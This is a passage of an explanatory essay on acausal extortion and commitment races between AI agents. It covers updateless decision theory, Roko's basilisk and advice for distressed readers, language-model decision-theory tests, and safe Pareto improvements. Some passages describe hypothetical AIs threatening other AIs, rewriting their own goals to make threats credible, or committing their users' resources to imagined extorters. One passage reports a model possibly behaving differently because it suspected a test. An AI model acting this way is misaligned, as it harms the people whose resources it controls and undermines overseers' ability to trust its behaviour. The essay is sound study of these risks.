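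Functional decision theory doesn't solve this problem, because it gives no rule for when an agent should stop learning and commit. Soto points out that an agent that follows it can still get into a commitment race if its beliefs at the time favour committing immediately.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent doesn't have to avoid information unless somebody is perversely punishing it for what it knows, because learning means responding to news in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed with this description, but replied that the agent still has to decide in advance which actions should depend on which facts. He doesn't think any rule for deciding this works well for every set of beliefs an agent might have. Soto's argument is stronger, since Yudkowsky's account explains how to act on one's starting beliefs but not what happens when two agents start with different ones.

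Competition might eliminate agents that commit to aggression based on untested beliefs, since that is a big gamble. Agents that keep adjusting to others may survive longer, but they might instead lose most of their resources to exploiters. Soto doesn't claim to know which effect is larger. He puts the chance that most superintelligences will converge on the same well-defined degree of updatelessness below 50%.

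### Open-minded updatelessness

One response is to let updateless agents correct their starting beliefs without giving up commitment altogether. Macé, Clifton and Kollin develop this idea in *Open-minded updatelessness* for agents who are unaware of some possibilities. Being unaware of a possibility is different from thinking it unlikely. A board-game player who has never heard of a rule hasn't given it any probability, even a low one.

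Their example is a game of Chicken in which one driver, the predictor, moves first and can perfectly foresee how the other driver will respond. The second driver loses 10 in a crash and 1 if she swerves when the predictor drives straight. She loses nothing if she drives straight and he swerves. A normal predictor swerves if he foresees that she will drive straight whatever he does, so a policy of always driving straight costs her nothing against him. But there might also be a "crazy" predictor, who drives straight regardless. If the chance of meeting one is p, always driving straight costs her 10p on average. Swerving whenever he drives straight costs her 1 against either predictor, because the normal one foresees it and takes advantage. She should therefore be willing to swerve if p is above 1/10. (This is the same threshold as in Bob's case, because a crash is ten times as bad as swerving,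 just as the threatened harm is ten times the demand.)

Now suppose that crazy predictors have never occurred to her. She commits to always driving straight, and then sees the predictor drive straight too, which she had thought impossible. At that point, she realises that he might be crazy. What she does next depends on the kind of updateless agent she is:

- A closed-minded agent sticks to her plan and crashes if he is crazy.
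- An open-minded agent asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start, if she had thought of them. She then follows whatever policy would have been best given that probability. She doesn't treat the fact that he drove straight as further evidence that he is crazy, so she is still updateless in that respect.

If the corrected probability is above 1/10, the open-minded driver swerves. But a normal predictor can foresee this and drive straight, which makes her think of crazy predictors and swerve for him too. She loses 1, whereas a closed-minded driver would lose nothing to him. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, no rule can guarantee both that an agent does what is best by its corrected beliefs and that nobody can exploit it in this way. They prefer an agent that does what is best by its corrected beliefs, and accept that it will sometimes be exploited.

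Demski (2024) defends open-minded updatelessness in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* with a different example, in which the person running the counterfactual mugging comes back a week later to ask for more money and explains that the second request is about the same coin toss. The agent's starting beliefs still give tails a 50% chance, so the calculation hasn't changed. An agent who never revises those beliefs would have to pay again, and keep paying as long as the requests continued. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a LessWrong wiki entry that Demski last edited in May 2026, describes the more general problem that an ordinary updateless agent in some sense doesn't learn. The open-minded version allows some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

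A closed-minded refuser has a similar problem if it keeps meeting extorters whose existence it never considered. It suffers the harm every time, and its policy doesn't allow it to respond differently.

Kokotajlo's main objection is that others can steer what an agent becomes aware of. An extorter who knows that her target is open-minded could make a kind of threat the target had never considered. Learning of the threat would make the target revise its starting beliefs and then give in. Kokotajlo thinks this brings back the commitment race, because agents would compete to adopt strange policies that change one another's beliefs.

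Defenders of the proposal answered that a target who gives in here would have wanted to give in if it had known about such extorters from the start. Others therefore have an incentive to make it aware only of things it would have wanted to know. Kokotajlo wasn't convinced that this made the exploitation any less objectionable. He conceded that an agent's reconstructed starting beliefs are probably harder to influence than its current ones, and that open-mindedness at least improves on naive consequentialism.

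The defenders' answer works only if the target revises its beliefs accurately. An agent that has just been surprised by a bizarre threat could easily overestimate how common such extorters are, and when the threatened harm is enormous, a small overestimate is enough to make it give in. However, extorters who never meet their targets should find it harder to steer them. The predictor changes the driver's mind by driving straight where she can see it, but Alice is too far away to show Bob anything, so she can only adopt a policy and hope that he thinks of it himself.

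### Would capable agents avoid the problem?

Yudkowsky says that commitment races occur only between agents who will "act like idiots" when someone else appears committed. Suppose two players must divide $10 and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Yudkowsky would consider $5 fair and accept a demand for $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand would then bring in slightly less than $5 on average, so the other player would gain nothing by making it, however early they committed. Yudkowsky also distrusts any argument that ends with the weaker reasoner winning because it stopped thinking first.

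It isn't obvious how to apply his method to extortion. On the figures used earlier, a sincere Alice breaks even when Bob pays a third of the time, so he could pay slightly less often without making her threats profitable. If she threatened him anyway, he would lose about $7,000 on average, instead of the $10,000 he would lose by always refusing. But a bluffer loses nothing when Bob refuses, so she would make about $330 from each target who followed this policy. Unless Bob can tell bluffers from sincere extorters, he has to refuse every time to keep threats unprofitable, and he then loses the full $10,000 to any sincere extorter who threatens him anyway.

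Kokotajlo agrees with Yudkowsky that agents who deserve to be called rational will probably handle these situations well. He worries that the AIs people build won't be rational in that sense. If their designers asked experts for a theory of rationality, the experts would probably offer causal or evidential decision theory, or standard game theory, all of which he counts as consequentialist in his narrow sense. An AI could also pick up such ideas early on and get caught in a race before it was wise enough to see the danger.

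Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, is less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. He has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and he doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general theory. Yudkowsky conceded that there is a structural problem he doesn't know how to resolve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution ought to have. Yudkowsky's confidence is much less reassuring because it doesn't rest on a known method.

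Greater intelligence may not solve this problem. Soto thinks it's reasonable to expect a superintelligence to succeed where people fail if the task has a fixed level of difficulty, such as beating a human at the board game Go. But bargaining with other superintelligences may be more like playing Go against a copy of oneself, which doesn't get easier as one gets cleverer. Smarter agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a bit more than their share.

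Kokotajlo is fairly optimistic, despite making the problem one of his main priorities. He expects societies of AIs to coordinate better than people do, and suggests that an AI could put off thinking about hostile agents until it had a better theory of how to deal with them. He also notes that aggression is a poor strategy in a population where many agents resist it. Most people would pay to free a kidnapped relative, but kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. This is a good reply for AIs that share a planet, but distant extorters have no government over them, so something like Critch's norms would have to suppress extortion instead.

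*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, makes the most confident case for optimism ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence). It describes a friendly superintelligence that simulates other possible histories and finds a paperclip maximizer in one of them. The maximizer knows that some civilisations will simulate it, and it threatens to torture any that don't make paperclips. Shutting down the simulation doesn't help, because a similar maximizer may exist elsewhere. The civilisation should have committed to refusing such threats before running the simulation.

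According to the post, an agent can think for as long as it likes about what to commit to, as long as it commits before simulating anyone else. Rocks with ultimatums aren't a worry, because a rock is either too stupid to have any power or was made by a cleverer agent, which is then the real bargaining partner.

Both sides might still commit to too much, so the post proposes a rule that limits the damage. Suppose two agents divide a pie, and each wants 51% and will let the other keep no more than 49%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%. It then destroys a further half a percentage point of the other's pie for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If both end up with x%, then

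x = 49 − ½(51 − x),

which gives x = 47. Each loses only three points compared with an even split. The extra punishment is there to deter an agent from demanding 70% on the off chance that the other side will accept 30%.

This works well for small disagreements, but the losses grow quickly. Under the same rule, two agents who each wanted 60% and allowed the other 40% would get 20% each, and if each wanted two thirds, they would destroy the whole pie. According to the post, superintelligences will probably guess each other's demands closely enough to avoid this. Soto mainly disputes this prediction.

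The post's author began to doubt the solution within a day, because an agent deciding what to commit to might accidentally imagine the other side accurately and so come under its influence before committing. The author still gave the solution a 75% chance of working, but three days later reported a "possibly fatal flaw". Suppose Bob refuses all threats except those from rocks that became rocks before they could find out about this exception. The exception helps him whenever he meets such a rock, and it doesn't seem to encourage anyone to become one, because it excludes any agent it influenced. But if targets generally reason like this, an agent can profit by turning itself into a rock early, before learning how they will respond, which restarts the race to commit first.

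This is the problem of bad starting beliefs in another form, because Bob seems to have no influence over extorters who committed without considering him. The author saw a possible solution in the idea that even a complicated mind may make decisions using procedures simple enough for a simpler mind to imagine. In that case, Bob's refusal might influence those extorters after all. The author no longer claims that resisting acausal influence is easy, but still thinks the sharing rule might keep a small overlap between commitments from causing a disaster.

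### What counts as giving in?

Refusal can also fail when nobody intends to extort anyone. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AIs that think about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When they meet many years later, these commitments lock them into all-out war.

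The two standards can lead to very different splits. Suppose Alice and Bob have $100 to divide and Bob has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Alice about $67 and Bob about $33, so that each gets two thirds of the most they could use. If Alice follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and Bob follows Nash, she asks for $67 and he asks for $50. Each thinks the other is demanding too much and refuses to give in. If they have also committed to punishing bullies, each will see the other's punishment as a threat being carried out.

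Even people who know each other well disagree about this. During a board game, a friend told Kokotajlo that he was committing to make him lose if he made a certain move. In their circle this was normal and fun, but Kokotajlo suspects that most people would have considered it unsportsmanlike or even bullying. (He made the move anyway.)

Agents who refuse threats can also disagree about retaliation. The 2025 post suggests committing to do half as much harm back to anyone who harms you. Yudkowsky says he doesn't work out how to threaten people back, because he doesn't want to fill the world with agents who do that. An agent following the post's policy could look like an extorter to one following Yudkowsky's.

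Careful reasoning may not lead agents to the same standard of fairness. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, sees no strong reason to expect AIs to bargain in similar enough ways to agree on what is fair. He also argues that becoming updateless doesn't remove an agent's incentive to limit how much its decisions depend on what others decide. If Alice knows that Bob refuses high demands, she has a reason to ask for less, but if Bob knows that Alice always makes high demands, he has a reason to accept them. Each would rather be the one who doesn't adjust. DiGiovanni does expect smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but he thinks the usual arguments for this are overconfident.

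Kokotajlo has suggested giving an AI a nearly absolute rule against letting itself be exploited, along with a classifier that recognises exploitation. A clever adversary might find demands that the classifier misses. If the designers made the classifier broad enough to catch them all, the AI might refuse reasonable offers and get into needless conflicts. Kokotajlo thinks the difficulty might be manageable, partly because an AI could keep improving the classifier as it learned. Others would rather add a failsafe for when demands clash, such as a safe Pareto improvement, which changes how the agents bargain so that all of them are better off.

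Distance makes misunderstandings harder to clear up. Agents who meet can ask what the other side considers fair before either does any damage, whereas Alice and Bob would each have to predict it. But distance also lets them ask for nothing, which neighbours competing for the same resources may not be able to do. If Bob makes no demands of distant agents and punishes none of them, they have little reason to regard him as a bully, though he also gives up whatever he could have gained from acausal trade.

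## Could people today be targets, or only advanced AI systems?

The popular worry about acausal extortion is that a future AI will punish people alive today for failing to help it. Researchers who work on the subject mostly worry that powerful AI systems will threaten one another. Advanced AIs might be good targets even if people are not, so an argument that answers the popular worry may not answer the researchers' worry.

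### Why people make poor targets

A LessWrong user once asked for one clear reason not to worry about acausal extortion that would hold no matter how much a person had already thought about it. Other users offered several reasons, and the asker argued against most of them.

The best argument came from one of the site's moderators, who extended Yudkowsky's point about how well a target must know an extorter. A person would have to understand a superintelligence well enough to tell a sincere threat from a bluff. The moderator thinks this might take a brain the size of a planet, and that someone vaguely imagining a future AI doesn't come close. The AI would know this, so it could accept help from anyone who was frightened without using any resources to punish everyone else.

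The asker replied that a rough understanding might be enough. Someone who can't predict a chess engine's moves still knows that it would rather lose a pawn than its queen, and can similarly guess that a future AI would want to exist. That guess is reasonable, but it provides little basis for predicting whether the AI would follow through on a threat. A novice who knows a queen's value still can't tell whether an engine has left its queen undefended by mistake or as a trap.

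A better objection is that the AI might gain so much from people's help that punishing them would be worthwhile even if it barely changed their behaviour. Suppose one person's help is worth a trillion times the resources needed to punish one person. By the same calculation as for Alice's bluff, a sincere threat beats a bluff if it raises the chance that a person helps by as little as one in a trillion. In an earlier argument, someone asked whether a superintelligence could push the relevant probability below about 1 in 10²⁴, and Nate Soares answered "Flatly: yes."

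The AI compares how often people would help a sincere extorter with how often they would help a bluffer. People who are only imagining the AI behave the same way in both cases, because they have no access to the real AI's intentions. The difference is then zero, and multiplied by a trillion it is still zero. Nobody can prove that it is exactly zero, since a person and an AI might share some step of reasoning that bears on whether the AI follows through. But nobody has identified such a step, and it might make people less willing to help.

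Knowing about updateless decision theory does little to change this. A person can understand the theory in detail and still make decisions in the ordinary human way, so an AI can't infer what they will do from what the theory recommends.

Another answer was that few people give in, so the threat isn't worth making unless punishing everyone else takes very few resources. The asker objected that this protects most people but not somebody who has thought about the threat in depth. This is fair if the AI can find such people with few resources. However, the AI gains no more from threatening somebody who worries and then does nothing for it than from threatening somebody who has never heard of it.

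The AI would also have to reconstruct a particular person from whatever records survive. According to one commenter, enough of the person's brain state would have to survive, the AI would have to find simulating them worthwhile, and it would have to want to torture them in particular when they could no longer affect anything. The commenter put the chance at about 1 in 10 billion, give or take a factor of a hundred. This estimate is a guess, but several of the steps look unlikely.

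Finally, the AI has to care about influencing people who lived before it. Not every superintelligence would, although the asker expected otherwise. An AI that uses causal decision theory would rewrite itself only to influence predictions made after the change, so it would have no reason to start punishing people for choices they made earlier. To have such a reason, an AI would need to start with a non-causal decision theory or acquire one in training. Present language models mostly give non-causal answers, so this is a weaker reason to doubt that people today could be targets than it would be if developers were building purely causal agents.

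### Opposite demands

People also don't know what a future extorter would want. As Roko himself came to think, an AI that punishes people for not helping it may be matched by one that punishes them for helping. Other extorters could have stranger demands that nobody has thought of.

The asker thought some demands were more salient than others. Many people have heard of Roko's basilisk, so "help to build the AI" might be a Schelling point, an option people settle on without communicating because it stands out. An AI that punishes people for obeying the basilisk is a more complicated idea and seems less likely. So the two risks needn't cancel out, and even a 1% chance of torture would be worth avoiding.

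The asker is right that one demand could be more likely than its opposite, so the two need not cancel out. But a person who wants to act on this needs to know which is more likely. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an AI that punishes people who don't help and a 0.9% chance of one that punishes people who do. Helping then reduces the risk of punishment by a tenth of a percentage point. If the two figures are reversed, helping increases the risk by the same amount, and nobody can estimate such probabilities to within a tenth of a percentage point.

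Salience also helps less than it seems to, because what stands out to people in a LessWrong discussion has little effect on which AI gets built. "Help to build the AI" is also ambiguous, because making one AI more likely makes its rivals less likely. The asker suggested that AIs indifferent to human welfare might act together, since they would all accept human suffering to exist in more possible worlds. Another user answered that such AIs would probably differ from one another as much as they differ from AIs that value people. Both are speculating, but a coalition looks hard to form among agents that each want to exist in place of the others.

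### Pascal's mugging

The asker wanted a more persuasive reason than the usual ones to refuse "Pascal's mugger". In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of this thought experiment, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to reward him with a vast number of extra days of happy life. Pascal is almost sure that the man is lying. But if Pascal thinks there is a 1 in N chance that the man is telling the truth, the mugger can promise a reward worth more than N times as much as the wallet, and handing it over then has the higher expected value. The mugger can do this for any N that Pascal picks in advance, because he can make the promise as large as he likes.

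A frightened reader of Roko's post reasons in much the same way. The reader can always imagine a punishment terrible enough to outweigh its small probability. A person who acts on this reasoning will change what they do each time they hear a new frightening story.

The likeness is weaker in other respects. A common reply to the mugger is that he is just as likely to be a malevolent magician who will torture Pascal for paying. With the basilisk, the two possibilities aren't quite so evenly matched, because an AI probably would prefer to exist. People also actually expect superintelligent AI, as the asker pointed out, whereas nobody expects magic. But the extortion also depends on other conditions, which are much less likely to be met.

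The case for refusing is also stronger against acausal extortion than in Pascal's mugging, because a policy of refusing can stop an extorter from making her threat, whereas Pascal's policy doesn't affect whether the mugger has magic powers. Between advanced AIs, the probabilities might not be small, in which case the comparison to Pascal's mugging wouldn't be a reason to ignore the problem.

### Advice for people who are distressed

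The moderator argues that frightened readers should stop thinking about extorters if doing so is dangerous, and that worrying about them is a waste of time if it isn't. He recommends sleep, exercise, company, finding something else interesting to think about, and talking to friends in person or by video instead of by text. For intrusive, persistent thoughts, he recommends seeing a psychiatrist. He guesses that depression or anxiety needing medical attention plays a part in more than 30% of cases that last longer than a month.

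### Why advanced AI might be different

Wei Dai agreed with Yudkowsky about people but was still worried about advanced AIs. He thinks the argument that people are safe will not hold for those AIs, whether or not they have the values their designers intended.

Most of the reasons above are weaker for advanced AI systems. An AI might understand another AI well enough to know whether the other was bluffing, and might work out what it wanted. If many copies of one system were running, an extorter wouldn't need to find the rare individual who gives in, because they would all follow the same policy.

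These changes are clearest for AIs that share a design or can read each other's code. But such AIs can usually communicate as well, so most threats between them would be ordinary extortion. An AI in another region of the universe would have to reason about minds it had never encountered, built by a civilisation it knew nothing about. A superintelligence would surely do this better than a person, but perhaps not well enough. The problem of opposite demands also remains, since a more capable AI may think of more extorters as well as understand each one better. So Dai is right that people can't infer the safety of AIs from their own, but this doesn't show that threats against AIs would succeed.

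People could still lose a great deal without being targets. An AI managing their resources might give those resources to an imagined extorter, or refuse and bring about something terrible. It might also do either because its users told it to. Dai therefore wants AIs whose philosophical competence grows along with their other abilities, so that they can correct their users' mistakes instead of just deferring. He thinks fully understanding acausal extortion depends on philosophical problems that people probably won't solve soon without help from a superintelligence.

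To take part in acausal extortion, an AI would need enough predictive power to work out how the other side's policy depends on its own. It would also need a decision theory that responds to acausal influence, so an AI that reasons purely causally could be neither target nor extorter. It would also need the authority to commit resources. A chatbot that says it would give in to an extorter hasn't handed over any resources, and an AI agent that needs approval for every large expense can't commit much on its own.

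An AI might try to strengthen its position by changing its own goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* describes a fictional AI that gives itself an enormous aversion to giving in to blackmail and makes sure potential blackmailers know. An AI could similarly make its threats credible by giving itself a strong dislike of breaking its word. Such changes usually make sense only if the AI expects them to serve its old goals better, cares how others treat it, and has goals that others can at least partly observe. Distant agents can't observe the AI's goals, so the AI would still have to rely on them to predict the change.

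### What tests of language models have found

In 2024 Oesterheld and co-authors published a set of questions, now called DTBench, about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents or predictors do. Models that understood the decision theories better also tended to favour evidential answers over causal ones. According to Epoch AI, DTBench has 407 questions that test understanding and have correct answers, and 130 that test a model's attitudes. Random guessing gets 40% of the understanding questions right.

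Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of those 407 questions correctly. Current models can therefore identify what the main theories recommend when given a description of the situation. DTBench doesn't test the much harder task of predicting a real agent that nobody has described.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reproduces the 2024 finding on attitudes, and adds that models agree more with evidential decision theory when they spend longer reasoning. But this agreement could also reflect functional decision theory, which gives the same answer to most of the questions but a different one about blackmail by a good predictor.

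Anthropic therefore looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 had explicitly considered what functional decision theory or a closely related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that this recommendation matched the evidential answer, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that the two differed, and it chose the functional decision theory answer 10 times. This suggests that the model leans towards functional decision theory, though 12 transcripts is a small sample and no expert had checked what the theory recommends on these questions.

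Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, looks less consistent. Cooper reviewed 17 attitude questions on which it hadn't fully agreed with the evidential answer. She judged that functional decision theory gives the same answer as evidential decision theory on 13 of them, so on those the model departed from both theories.

Models' stated views also depend on how one asks. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal check from early 2026, found that seven leading models would all take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* had reported the same of older models in 2025. The 2026 tester then reduced the million-dollar prize to $1,001. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking one box is then worth about $991 on average and taking both about $1,010, so even an evidential agent should take both. DeepSeek and Grok both did this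 calculation. DeepSeek switched to two boxes, but Grok still took one. In another informal test, Fable 5 took both boxes by default, but took one when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers.

Training can shift these views too. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* (2026) describes an experiment that trained Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The model played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Both players got 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected, while a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator lost 1. The experimenters collected 16 answers to each prompt and scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15. If eight of the 16 cooperate, a cooperator averages about −0.07 and a defector about 1.07, so training favours defection, even though every copy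 would score higher if all cooperated than if all defected.

After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct when asked in the abstract. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from evidential to causal and only two moved the other way. The experimenters chose a simple set-up that would produce the effect with few resources, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. For comparison, they asked Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which theory they preferred, and each chose functional decision theory all 100 times. If training made a model follow causal decision theory consistently, the model would be safer from distant extorters but more vulnerable to nearby ones.

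All of this evidence comes from models' written answers. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine models behave in a prisoner's dilemma when given the other player's similarity to them, from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at a similarity between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. The exact rates are rough because each setting had ten trials, but the differences between models are large.

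The more worrying result for extortion is that some models needed little evidence of similarity. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. When Kundu and colleagues let models judge similarity by reading another model's reasoning, the models systematically rated themselves as highly similar to it. An agent that overestimates its link to others might wrongly think a distant extorter's policy depends on its own choice, and give in needlessly.

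None of these tests shows a model making an acausal threat or giving in to one. The closest example is a DTBench question that closely resembles Soares and Fallenstein's company scandal case. Anthropic prints part of a transcript in which Mythos 5 works out that an evidential agent would pay and then rejects that answer. Anthropic warns that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a test. Causal decision theory also recommends refusing here, so the answer doesn't show whether Mythos 5 would refuse an extorter whom a causal agent would pay.

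## What would the research consist of?

A policy of refusing leaves Bob exposed to extorters who commit before considering how he would respond, and to those who threaten him by mistake. Most of the research a funder could pay for is aimed at making threats less harmful when they fail. Its main tool is the safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party better off whatever their original strategies were. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a charity, recommends SPIs in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), both for "acausal safety", which roughly means avoiding harmful mistakes between agents that never meet, and for conflict between AIs more broadly. Much less research deals with acausal interaction itself.

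The idea of an SPI grew out of work on threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work at the center in 2016, and Baumann named them in a 2017 blog post. Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) asks when people can be sure of making one without knowing how a negotiation would otherwise have gone. In its example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that turns out to contain oil. Each appoints an expert commission, which can send the army to claim the desert or yield it and use the army for defence. The payoffs are as follows, with Aliceland's first.

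| | Bobbesia claims | Bobbesia yields |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland claims | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country could also raise no army and send only its leader to claim the desert. If both countries did that, there would be no war and each would get 1. But an armed neighbour would invade an unarmed country, so the commissions ignore the unarmed options by default.

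Even if the two governments can't guess the probability of war, they can jointly instruct their commissions to use only the unarmed options, and to treat a clash between two unarmed claims as if it were worth −3 to each side. The commissions then face the same numbers as in the table, so they should choose as they would have before. If they would have gone to war, both countries now send their leaders and get 1 each instead of −3. In every other case the payoffs don't change.

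In symbols, let Γ be the original game and Γˢ the game that the commissions play under the new instructions. Let Π(Γ) be the outcome they reach in a game, and let u give the governments' true payoffs. Then Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty, for every player.

The proof for the desert needs two assumptions about the commissions. They never choose an option that is worse than some other option whatever the opponent does, and they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Nothing depends on how likely war was. (If each commission would have claimed the desert a quarter of the time, which is the game's symmetric equilibrium, war would have had a 1 in 16 chance and the SPI would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.)

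Each government has to make its instruction conditional on the other's, because otherwise Aliceland could tell its commission to bring an army after all. Neighbours who can read each other's instructions can do this fairly easily, so the theory is directly useful for AI systems that interact. Distant agents would each have to predict that the other had adopted the matching instruction.

The theory is also developing in a direction that helps only agents who share a world. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies an outside party who chooses which game a group of agents will play. A regulator could do this for AIs on Earth, but nobody can do it for Alice and Bob.

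### A surrogate goal with numbers

A surrogate goal is a harmless extra goal that draws threats away from what an agent's designers care about. Suppose Bob hands his negotiations to an AI agent that pays 60% of the time when Alice threatens to press her button. If Bob makes the agent mind Alice burning $490 of her own money exactly as much as it minds her pressing the button, it will pay 60% of the time in response to either threat.

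| | Alice threatens to press the button | Alice threatens to burn $490 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Bob's agent pays $1,000 | 60% | 60% |
| Cost to Alice of follow-through | $500 | $490 |
| Harm to Bob from follow-through | $10,000 | $0 |
| Alice's average gain | $400 | $404 |
| Bob's average loss | $4,600 | $600 |

Alice does slightly better by threatening to burn her own money, so she switches to that threat. Bob's agent concedes as often as before, but if Alice carries out her threat, she now destroys only her own money, which Bob doesn't care about.

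The $10 discount gives Alice a reason to switch. It should be small because it also makes threats cheaper for her. She now breaks even if 32.9% of targets pay, instead of 33.3%. The general requirement, which DiGiovanni calls "concession equivalence", is that the agent must be just as likely to give in to the surrogate threat as to an equally credible original threat that costs the extorter slightly more. If Alice isn't sure that Bob's agent has the surrogate goal, Bob may have to offer her a larger discount.

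Unlike a policy of refusing everything, a surrogate goal doesn't harm Alice, so she has no reason to resist it. Bob also doesn't have to work out whether refusing would have deterred her.

Bob could combine refusal with a surrogate goal. If he always refuses and one extorter in ten threatens him anyway, he loses $1,000 on average. He would lose nothing if all those extorters threatened to burn their own money instead. But extorters who threaten regardless are the least likely to switch, because someone who committed to harming Bob before considering how he would respond has probably not considered his surrogate goal either. Surrogate goals work best against extorters who study their targets and still expect some of them to give in.

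If the AIs can interact, Bob can announce his agent's surrogate goal and perhaps let Alice inspect the agent. If they can't, Alice would have to guess both that Bob's civilisation had given its AI a surrogate goal and which harmless thing it had chosen. If she guessed right, the benefit could be enormous, because she would threaten to make some worthless object instead of beings that suffer.

### Simulated conflict

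Another kind of SPI leaves the threats unchanged but changes what happens when bargaining breaks down. Two agents bargain as they otherwise would, but agree that if they fail, they will honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Suppose they are contesting a territory worth $100, that one side would win 60% of the time, and that fighting would cost each of them $30. A real war is worth $30 on average to the stronger side and $10 to the weaker. A simulated war with the same odds is worth $60 and $40, because neither side pays for fighting.

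DiGiovanni gives an example with less even-handed bargainers. Two agents are negotiating over the values of a superintelligent successor. One demands an equal share, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They could keep their demands but agree that, if neither gives way, each will try to take over without using doomsday devices. That outcome would still be terrible, but better for both than the device going off.

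Simulated conflict is most useful to AIs that want the same resources and can both check the simulation. Distant agents have no territory to fight over. They could still agree to do something harmless instead of carrying out a threat, but each would have to predict that the other would accept the result.

### When would each side agree?

An SPI makes everyone better off than they would be under their original strategies, but an agent might still decline one. Bob might worry that Alice will agree to the SPI and then demand more, because a clash would now harm her less. He might also worry that she will opt out and bargain harder against anyone who has opted in. And they might insist on different SPIs, which would recreate the bargaining problem they were trying to escape.

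Oesterheld has raised the further difficulty that an SPI, though better than the default, may not be a player's best option. Aliceland might do better still by ordering its commission always to claim the desert, so it isn't enough to show that the joint instruction is better than no special instruction.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the most developed answer. In its games, each player submits a computer program that can read the others' programs before it acts. Unlike the governments in the desert example, the players assign probabilities to what the others will do, and these may be wrong.

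In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. This could happen if each assistant is confident enough that the other will yield to insist on its own principal's favourite slot.

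A renegotiation program contains an ordinary program as its default. It computes what would happen if both sides followed their defaults and, if the result would be wasteful, looks for a better outcome. The more elaborate version addresses the problem of rival SPIs. Each program specifies a set of outcomes it would accept instead of the wasteful one, and this set can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, the programs pick an efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

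DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players who meet certain conditions will be willing to use programs that guarantee each of them at least the worst payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. For the meeting, that is 1 each instead of 0. The main conditions concern what players believe:

- Each is certain that the other won't treat a program worse merely because it is willing to renegotiate.
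- Each is also certain that the other won't respond to an offer of these minimal fallback outcomes by withdrawing something it would otherwise have accepted.

The proof also assumes that the rule for choosing from the overlap is well behaved, and that players who are indifferent choose the more accommodating program. The fallback Bob offers Alice after a clash is deliberately no better for her than the worst she could get from an efficient deal, so she shouldn't want to provoke a clash to get it.

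The case of Alice's button shows how the guarantee could help and where it might go wrong. The efficient outcomes are those in which she doesn't press the button. Among these, Bob does worst if he pays, which leaves him with $9,000, and Alice does worst if he doesn't, which leaves her with $10,000. If she carries out the threat, she is left with $9,500 and he is left with nothing. Under the guarantee, Alice would instead get at least $10,000 and Bob at least $9,000, perhaps because he destroys $1,000 of his own money and she leaves the button alone.

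This is much better for Bob if Alice was going to threaten him anyway. But a refusal no longer costs her $500, so if she expects this fallback, she gains from making threats even if only a few targets pay, whereas before she needed a third of them to pay. A surrogate goal largely avoids this problem because following through still costs her $490.

DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that Bob might want Alice to meet before he agrees to an SPI. Participation independence requires her demands to be the same as if he hadn't taken part. Foreknowledge independence requires them to be the same as if she had known in advance that he wouldn't. An agent that demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded 50% if it had known that the other side would opt out, meets the first condition but not the second.

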